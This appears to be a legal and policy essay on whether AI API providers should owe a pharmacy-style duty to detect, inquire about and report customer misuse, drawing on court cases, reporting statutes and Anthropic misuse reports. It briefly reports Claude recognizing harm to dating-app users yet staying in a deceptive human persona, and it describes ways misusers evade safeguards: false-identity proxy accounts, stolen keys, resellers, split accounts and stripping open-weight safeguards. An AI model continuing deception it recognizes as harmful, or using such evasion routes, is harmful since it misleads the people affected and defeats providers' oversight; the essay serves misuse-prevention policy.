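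Checks are more independent when they use different evidence. Cunningham and colleagues found that, on attempts to get past Anthropic's filters, the scores of two text classifiers agreed more closely with each other than with those of a detector that uses the model's internal activity. Combining the detector with one of the classifiers stopped more attacks than combining the two classifiers. Payment records and internet addresses are even less related to the text, so they would probably make a good second check on a content filter.

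The example also assumes that the 100 harmful accounts are unrelated. If they all belong to one organization and share a payment card, finding one can expose the rest. A detector that caught each account only 5% of the time would still have a 99% chance of catching at least one of the 100, if its misses were independent. The provider could then require much stronger evidence before flagging an account, and so flag fewer honest customers. This is a strong argument for tracing networks, but it works only if the organization has left links between its accounts.

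The base rate of misuse is unknown and varies with the kind of misuse. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Its automated safeguards and investigators found these accounts, so the figure leaves out any misusers that both missed. The distillation campaigns involved many thousands of accounts but far fewer organizations.

### Identity checks and verified access

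A full know-your-customer check on every API user would burden millions of people to find a few misusers. Anthropic can instead require account holders to verify their identity when its systems detect signs of resale, or of use from a country where it does not sell Claude. It bans accounts that fail. This check works like the second stage in the calculation, and it uses different evidence from a filter that reads requests.

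The people verification is meant to catch can get around it through proxy services, which open accounts with false identities and stolen cards. In February 2026 Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programs and startups, because false accounts most often came through those routes.

A provider may know who a user is without knowing their purpose. Two of the biology cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report involved researchers who used Claude to study or redesign venoms and toxins. Such work can lead to painkillers as well as poisons. Anthropic's biology filter let most of it through, as intended, because the filter mainly stops novices from learning to make known biological weapons.

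Anthropic concluded that classifiers cannot reliably judge intent in such technical work. It argues that a provider can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only through a trusted-access program. The provider would confirm that a user and their institution are legitimate, keep some data to detect misuse, and still filter the most dangerous requests. The institution would be an identifiable party vouching for the user's work, much as a prescriber does by signing a prescription.

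The toxin cases also show a weakness in this plan. The researchers described their work as part of state-supported programs, so an identity check might only have confirmed that they were scientists. A provider would also have to decide which institutions and projects to trust. Anthropic avoided that judgment by banning the accounts for evading its regional restrictions. When it searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, so even in this group, treating them all as dangerous would have produced mostly false positives.

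Verified access has a clearer use in cybersecurity. The hackers of September 2025 claimed to work for security firms, and a program that required proof of employment would have tested that claim. Anthropic also does not offer its Mythos models to the general public, and by September 2026 it had seen no distillation attempts against them. This is weak evidence that restriction works, since outsiders had little opportunity to try. An independent researcher may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose than a proxy service with forged documents.

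### Resellers, missing logs and hidden users

A reseller's account mixes requests from unrelated people. Anthropic found one that served more than a dozen customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a matter of days. One customer used Claude to write a grant application for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Reviewing the account's sessions would have been confusing because it had no single user or purpose. Its links to other accounts were more revealing, since the operator logged in through proxies also used by a group of accounts that Anthropic had already banned.

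End users may not know they are using the provider's model. Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude, according to Anthropic. One engineer at a Chinese state-owned company shared internal code and passwords, believing the answers came from Moonshot's model, Kimi. An identity check on the false account could not have identified this engineer, and Anthropic had no ordinary way to ask what the requests were for.

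Some customers have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the provider stores none of their content. Anthropic lists abuse of this arrangement among the ways researchers linked to states of concern get around its controls. In its biology work, Anthropic searched a month of activity, but investigators could not do that for a customer with zero data retention.

Keeping logs for a short time only partly solves this. If a provider deleted content after 30 days, an investigator who discovered the Alibaba campaign at the end of July could not read the text from May and most of June. The investigator could connect the accounts from those months only through payment and timing records.

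A stolen API key can make a misuser look like an established customer. Hackers whom Anthropic linked to the criminal group ShinyHunters took an AI key from one victim and used it for about three weeks to attack other organizations. Any check on the account holder would have identified the company whose key was stolen. The provider could have noticed only a change in how the account was used, and the company might have noticed an unusual bill.

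Sometimes the API customer deceives its own users. In April 2026 Anthropic discovered that a Chinese app studio was using Claude to write messages for more than 20 dating apps. Over two weeks, the studio used more than 4,700 invented personas to send about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. It advertised the service as fully human. It also paid real people, who appeared in the same feed as the personas, to make the video calls that the personas could not.

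Anthropic says the deception was not visible in any single exchange because the studio's instructions resembled those of an ordinary role-play app. The studio told the personas never to admit they were automated, a possible red flag, but a legitimate role-play app might also want its characters to stay convincing. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude recognized the harm in its reasoning, such as when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character.

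The studio used other companies' models to give the paid workers suggested replies and to produce pictures, so no provider saw the whole operation. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies and gave Apple and Google details about the apps. The clearest evidence of deception, the claim that every match was human, appeared in the studio's advertising and not in its API requests.

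## Applying the duty to an API provider, element by element

No federal rule imposes on API providers anything like the pharmacist's corresponding responsibility. People harmed by someone's misuse of an API would have to rely on general law, and their most obvious argument is that a provider who keeps serving a known wrongdoer becomes an accomplice. Since 2023 the Supreme Court has rejected three versions of that argument.

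### Serving known wrongdoers

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), victims of an ISIS attack sued social media companies whose platforms the group had used to recruit and raise money. They alleged that the companies knew this and failed to remove the accounts. The Court found the allegations insufficient because the companies had given ISIS no special treatment or encouragement.

In 2025 the Court unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against seven American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels. The Volokh Conspiracy's *S. Ct. Unanimously Rejects Mexico's Lawsuit Against Smith & Wesson* (2025), a post on a legal blog, reproduces much of Justice Elena Kagan's opinion. She drew three rules from earlier cases:

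1. An accomplice usually helps with a specific crime. Someone accused of aiding a whole category of crimes must have given "pervasive, systemic, and culpable" help.
2. Failing to act rarely makes someone an accomplice unless they had an "independent duty to act."
3. Ordinary merchants are not accomplices just because they know that some customers will misuse the goods.

Kagan contrasted the gun manufacturers with the wholesaler in *Direct Sales*, which had promoted its customer's illegal purchases.

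An API provider that sells to everyone on the same terms looks more like the gun manufacturers. Both may also be two steps from the wrongdoer, since the manufacturers sold through distributors and many providers reach end users through apps. But Mexico could not name the rogue dealers, whereas a provider may have records on a particular account. Its model also writes an answer for each requester, which is harder to call passive than hosting a post.

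The second rule matters most for the pharmacy analogy. Pharmacies have an independent duty under federal drug rules, but API providers do not. If Congress imposed one on them, a provider's failure to act could count against it much more easily.

### What Cox knew about its subscribers

In *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a company with more specific information. Cox sells internet access to about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a firm working for music companies sent it 163,148 notices identifying connections used to share music illegally. Cox warned and suspended subscribers, and could end a subscriber's service after 13 notices. In that period it cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Cox said its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement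 identified. A jury awarded the music companies $1 billion.

The Court reversed the verdict. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a service provider is liable for its users' copyright infringement only if it intended the infringement. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the provider encouraged infringement or that the service has no substantial lawful use. Knowing about infringement and doing too little to stop it is not enough. According to Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, the opinion seems to discard an older test under which a company was liable if it knew of the infringement and materially contributed to it.

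Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought Thomas's rule too narrow. She would have kept the common law of aiding and abetting, which lets a court infer intent when someone acts while substantially certain of the result. Her example is someone who hands over a gun knowing the recipient will shoot somebody. Cox did not have that kind of knowledge, because each notice identified a connection and not the person using it. Some connections belonged to smaller internet companies with thousands of customers.

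Under Sotomayor's approach, an API provider's position would depend on the account. A reseller's account resembles the smaller internet company's connection. If an account has one user and one of the provider's employees has read that user's requests, the provider may know who is asking and why, though suspicion would still fall short of substantial certainty. Sotomayor also warned that Thomas's rule would let an internet company sign up a customer who admitted that a rival had cut him off for piracy. A banned API customer could likewise move from one provider to another.

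*Cox* interprets the Copyright Act, so it does not control a lawsuit over a killing or a hacked network. Within copyright, the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) predicts that it will be harder to hold AI companies liable for what their users do. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (2026), a law firm's advisory, says an AI company would still be at risk if it promoted infringing uses. Defendants in other kinds of cases can cite *Cox* as persuasive authority, especially alongside the two earlier rulings.

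### Section 230 and a model's own words

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so it protects a social network when a user posts a threat. A model's answer is different because the provider's own system generated it, although the user's question prompted it.

How the law applies to AI output is still debated, according to Reason magazine. OpenAI's Sam Altman told a Senate hearing in 2023 that he did not think Section 230 was "even the right framework," Semafor reports. The Florida judge who allowed a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed in 2025 did not directly address Section 230 and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. In the lawsuit over the Florida State University shooting, a victim's widow argues that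 the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

Courts have begun to consider related questions about advertising. The law firm Katten's *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) describes *Bouck*, a ruling that a platform may be a "creator" of unlawful content because of its generative AI tools. The court had to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true, and its decision does not bind other courts.

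Even where Section 230 applies, it may now give less protection. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the law is a defense to liability, not an immunity from being sued. In *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, Masnick (2026) criticizes the ruling because he thinks the law's main value was ending weak cases early.

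Section 230 is also a poor fit for a claim that a provider should have closed an account or called the police. The user's questions are information from someone else, but the provider does not publish them to anyone.

### How far courts could go alone

Negligence law offers plaintiffs a better route than accomplice liability because it does not require intent. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan argues that negligence should be the main basis of liability for AI developers. He proposes that when a model behaves much as a human criminal would, a jury should be able to hear the case without further evidence of carelessness. He also warns that the threat of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing risks, and concludes that regulation before release is urgently needed.

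Evidence of care can help a developer. According to the law firm Quinn Emanuel, OpenAI won a 2025 Georgia defamation case over false statements by ChatGPT partly because it had worked hard to reduce such errors. A provider that investigated flagged accounts could make a similar argument, but the investigations would also be evidence of what it knew.

State governments may also create duties through settlements. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general filed coordinated suits against OpenAI in October 2026. Settlements required drug suppliers to build order-monitoring systems, and an AI company could agree to something comparable, though the agreement would not bind its competitors.

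Without a statute, courts could probably hold a provider liable for careless answers and for knowingly continuing to help a particular person commit a crime. Some courts might add a duty to warn, like the one therapists have. Courts would find it much harder to create a general duty to notice and resolve red flags. Negligence cases begin after an injury, whereas the DEA revoked the registrations of two CVS stores without proving that any customer had overdosed. A judge deciding one lawsuit also cannot easily establish a list of flags, decide how long records must be kept or create an office to receive reports.

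### Laws that separate looking from reporting

Legislators have several models, which differ mainly in whether a company must look for wrongdoing or only report what it finds.

| Law | Must the company look? | What it must report | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on child sexual abuse material, 18 U.S.C. 2258A | No | Apparent offenses it actually knows about | A national clearinghouse, which passes reports to the police |
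| US bank secrecy rules | Yes | Transactions it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect are criminal, usually from $5,000 | The Treasury's financial crimes bureau, FinCEN |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | No general duty | Suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety | Police or judicial authorities |
| US rule on suspicious drug orders | Yes | Orders of unusual size, pattern or frequency | DEA |

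The child abuse law states that it does not require a company to monitor its users or search their files. OpenAI and Anthropic already report under it. The law works reasonably well without a duty to search because many companies scan voluntarily and software can match an image against a list of known illegal ones. The company doesn't have to resolve the user's purpose, because such an image is illegal regardless, whereas a question about a toxin could come from a student, a doctor or a poisoner.

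Banks must monitor transactions, and FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2023. A bank that misses a criminal can face heavy penalties, but it risks little by filing a needless report because the law protects it for reporting. Banks therefore file defensively, reporting customers mainly to protect themselves. Pharmacists had a similar reason to refuse doubtful prescriptions. The volume of bank reports makes the important ones harder to find. Banks are also not allowed to tell customers about the reports, so a customer cannot correct a mistake.

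Article 18 has a narrower trigger. A hosting service, which stores information at its users' request, must promptly inform the authorities when it becomes aware of information that raises a suspicion that such a crime has happened or is likely. Suspicion is a lower threshold than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required in June 2025, so Article 18 might have required a report about a similar European account. It is less clear whether Article 18 covers an API provider, particularly one that stores no content.

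### Proposals for AI providers

Ansari describes know-your-customer proposals for AI training under which companies renting out computing power would keep records, verify customers and enforce rules for the government. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training powerful models. None of the main rules Ansari compared, including the EU AI Act's computing thresholds, imposes a duty tied to the use of a model after training.

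Other measures require AI companies to report on themselves. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, including a loss of control over a model that injures someone. Canada's Bill C-34 would require chatbot companies to disclose their criteria for calling the police. Neither would require a company to find out why a customer is asking a suspicious question.

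A know-your-customer rule would be simpler to enforce than a red flag duty because an inspector could check whether the provider had verified each account. But knowing who a user is does not show why they are making a request, and most users ask for nothing risky, so the rule should require verification only for risky capabilities or after a red flag.

### When a required search becomes the government's search

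The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by private companies. A provider can therefore read its customers' requests and tell the police what it finds, if its contracts and privacy law allow it. But the amendment can apply if the government compels the search. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied it to drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal regulations.

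Two cases about child abuse images show how this could affect reports from an AI company. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), a federal appeals court treated the national clearinghouse as part of the government, or as its agent, and held that an analyst there had conducted a search by opening an email and attachments that AOL had not examined. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software had matched a user's files with known images, but no employee had looked at them. The Ninth Circuit held that the police needed a warrant to open the files.

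If a statute ordered providers to search all conversations for signs of crime, defendants would argue that each search was a government search and that courts should exclude the evidence. The government could reply that banks already monitor for signs of crime, but the Supreme Court held in 1976 that customers have little constitutional privacy in their bank's records, and a long conversation with a model is more like a private letter.

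A safer statute would let providers decide whether to search content and require them to report only what they find. A human reviewer should read the relevant exchange before the provider reports it, so that police need not look at more than the company has already seen. A rule could still require providers to monitor billing and connection records, which reveal less than content does. However, a provider that chose not to screen content would find less to report.

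### Trigger: a short list of serious harms

In *Holiday CVS* and *East Main Street*, the DEA treated facts such as long travel distances and cash payments as red flags. Those facts mattered because the goods were already restricted. An API provider sells mostly unrestricted answers to millions of people, so a similarly broad list would flag a huge number of customers. Even in pharmacies, the list used against Walgreens flagged half of all opioid prescriptions.

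The duty would therefore have to begin with a few subjects where misuse could kill many people or cause comparable damage, such as biological weapons and attacks on critical computer systems. The provider would flag a question on one of these subjects only if it also found another sign, such as a pattern across the account, a false identity or evidence of resale. This would reduce the number of honest customers flagged.

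Legislators could publish the subjects and kinds of evidence in advance, as Texas does for pharmacists. That would answer much of the fair notice complaint. Providers would need to keep exact thresholds private, as drug distributors must.

### Knowledge: an account, not a population

*Holiday CVS* accepted reason to know that a prescription was invalid, while *Neumann's* required knowledge. Reviewers of AI requests have no established professional practice, so a jury applying a reason-to-know standard would have to invent one after a disaster.

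Liability for serving a particular account should therefore require actual knowledge or willful blindness. That rule alone would give providers a reason to leave their flags unread. A separate duty to review flags within a fixed time would fix this, if missing the deadline were a breach regardless of anyone's state of mind. This duty would follow *Masters*, where an order held by the software stayed suspicious until somebody cleared it.

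Pharmacies never raised the question of whether a model's statements show what its maker knows. Claude wrote in its reasoning that some users of the fake dating apps were being harmed, but it is possible that no Anthropic employee knew. Treating every such passage as the company's knowledge would be unfair, because nobody reads most of the millions of conversations it handles. Courts have not settled what a model's statements prove about its maker. Robby Starbuck's lawsuit accuses Google of building bias against him into its AI, and some of his evidence came from the chatbot itself. Claims Journal (2026) reports that the judge thought it too early to rule out his claim.

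### Resolving a flag without a prescriber

An API provider has no prescriber to call and no register of legitimate purposes to check. It can ask the requester about their purpose, but someone planning misuse can lie. Even in a pharmacy, a call to the doctor may not resolve a red flag, as *Holiday CVS* showed.

Some fields have people who can vouch for a requester. American laboratories must register with the government before possessing certain dangerous pathogens, and many research institutions have biosafety committees. A provider could ask a biology customer for the name of a responsible officer, then contact that person through the institution's public phone number. Masters' written protocol similarly required staff to verify a pharmacy's explanation independently. A laboratory registration would not prove that a particular question was legitimate, and some honest computational work requires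 no registration.

No one can vouch for a novelist asking about a murder or a teenager describing violent thoughts, and demanding documents from them would be pointless and intrusive. A provider could still ask them a question in the conversation, offer help or decline to give a dangerous detail, but the pharmacist's duty to resolve the flag does not apply here.

When an app company stands between the provider and the end user, the app company should make the first inquiry because it may know the user. The provider should check the answer itself if the app company is the suspect.

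### Recording the decision, not the conversation

The DEA treated notes as nearly decisive in *Gulf Med* and *Pharmacy Place*. Records are just as useful to an API provider, but conversations contain private speech, and some customers have zero data retention.

The provider could record the date, the type of flag, the question it asked, the answer it received, the decision and the reviewer's name. It could keep this note for two years, as pharmacies keep dispensing records, and delete ordinary conversations on its usual schedule. It would need to keep the passages that led to the flag longer than that schedule allows, under restricted access, at least while the customer could appeal. For customers with zero data retention, the provider would have to make the note when its filter processed the request, or keep no evidence.

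A missing note should count as evidence that nobody checked, but not as proof that the customer had a harmful purpose. The DEA's case against Neumann's lacked that proof.

### Refusing part of a service

A pharmacist who refused everyone was always safe under *Holiday CVS*, so an API provider's duty should follow Florida's later rule and require inquiries before refusal, unless the danger is immediate.

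API providers can also refuse more precisely than pharmacists usually can. They can block requests on one subject and still let the customer use the model for accounting or translation. A refused customer should receive a general reason and a chance to appeal to a person. The provider could withhold details that would help someone get past the filter to misuse the model.

A customer refused by one provider can go to another. Pharmacists can check state databases to see what other pharmacies dispensed, but API providers have no common record. A shared record would expose private activity and could spread a mistake to every provider, much as a high NarxCare score follows a patient. Providers could share evidence about organized networks, such as payment details and connection patterns, without circulating a list of everyone whose questions seemed suspicious.

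### Reporting less often than refusing

*Masters* treated reporting as a modest duty because suppliers sent business records to a regulator that already supervised their customers. Reporting an individual's conversation can bring the police to someone's home, so it should require stronger evidence than refusing a request does.

Article 18 is a sensible starting point for threats to life, but an American version would need to define how much evidence creates a suspicion. A provider should have a person review the case and, when time allows, make an inquiry before reporting it. Providers could send technical evidence of organized misuse that poses no immediate threat to a specialist body, which would combine it across providers. The DEA's suspicious-order database went neglected, so a legislature should fund people to read the reports before it penalizes companies for failing to send them.

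### Protection for honest service

Under the pharmacy cases, pharmacists who asked reasonable questions and still filled an invalid prescription had little protection. Florida's pharmacy board encouraged pharmacists to serve legitimate patients but could not protect the pharmacists from the DEA.

An API statute could protect a provider that reviewed a flag on time, made a proportionate inquiry, recorded its reasons and honestly believed the answer. It should protect decisions to keep serving the customer as well as decisions to report. Otherwise the provider would still have reason to refuse whenever it had doubts, as many pharmacists did.

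A safe harbor for API providers would change little if they could ignore known misusers without risking liability, as *Cox* shows. Congress had offered internet companies protection from copyright suits if they adopted a policy of removing repeat infringers. Sotomayor argued that Thomas's rule left companies almost no reason to adopt one, because those that ignored infringers no longer faced much risk.

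### A small firm's questions

Tern Biologics, a hypothetical company with four employees, opens an API account in January and says it develops tests for animal diseases. For four months it asks about software, regulations and test results. In May it starts asking some questions about a virus that infects animals, and by June a few are about how such a virus might become more dangerous to people, though most of its requests are still ordinary.

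The provider's filter blocks three requests in June and flags the account. A reviewer sees the change in subject and asks for an explanation. The founder replies that Tern is helping a university with vaccine research but does not name the university. The reviewer accepts this, and the model continues to answer.

Under the *Holiday CVS* test, the provider has violated its duty, whatever the founder's real purpose, because it recognized a red flag and served the account without resolving it. An unnamed university does not resolve the flag any more than the unnamed nursing homes in Masters' files did. An expert might also argue that a reasonable provider would have noticed the change in May.

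Applying *Neumann's* to an API provider requires an equivalent of the invalid prescription. The nearest one is a request that in fact serves a harmful purpose. The provider would then be liable only if the purpose was harmful and the provider knew it.

| What happened at the provider | *Holiday CVS* | *Neumann's*, if Tern is honest | *Neumann's*, if Tern plans harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody read the flag | Violation | No violation | No violation |
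| The reviewer accepted the founder's unchecked reply | Violation | No violation | Probably no violation |
| The reviewer was almost certain of harm and avoided checking | Violation | No violation | Open question |
| The founder admitted a harmful plan and the provider kept answering | Violation | Does not arise | Violation |

The last case may already be a crime, because federal law prohibits knowingly helping an organization develop a biological agent for use as a weapon. A statute based only on *Neumann's* would therefore add little to existing law on the worst misuse of biology.

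Under the rebuilt duty, the reviewer would pause answers on the risky subject and leave the rest of Tern's service running. The provider would ask for the university's name and call its biosafety office. If the office confirmed the project, the provider would resume those answers and record why, but would keep its filter for the most dangerous material in place. If Tern could not support its explanation, the provider would keep those answers paused. It would report Tern only if it found evidence of planned harm.

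If Tern is honest and has a university partner, it would lose a few days. If it is honest but works alone, it might lose access to the subject altogether, a burden that would fall mainly on small firms and independent researchers. If it is dishonest, it might forge the partnership or split its questions among several accounts.

### Models that run without a provider

Tern could also download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the numerical values that make it work, and run it on its own computers. Nobody would receive its questions, so none of the seven elements would apply.

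Ansari's analysis suggests this is a limit on the whole approach. He found that none of the twenty mechanisms he studied was adequate against a highly capable state running a model itself. A user can also remove an open-weight model's safeguards by training it further. Ansari cites an argument that restricting access to such models without hardware controls only moves the risk elsewhere.

When a customer runs an open-weight model on rented computers, the cloud company still knows the account holder and can close the account, though it may not see the requests. A duty could cover a cloud company that offers the model as a finished service, because it receives requests much as any other API provider does. The duty could not cover a laboratory that runs the model on its own machines.

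The value of the duty therefore depends on how much more a provider's model can do than the best model a misuser can download. Florida's crackdown worked even though some users switched to heroin, but heroin was more dangerous to obtain and use than a prescribed tablet. A downloaded model carries no comparable risk for its user. If a downloadable model already does a task well, an API provider's refusal to do it would mostly inconvenience honest customers.
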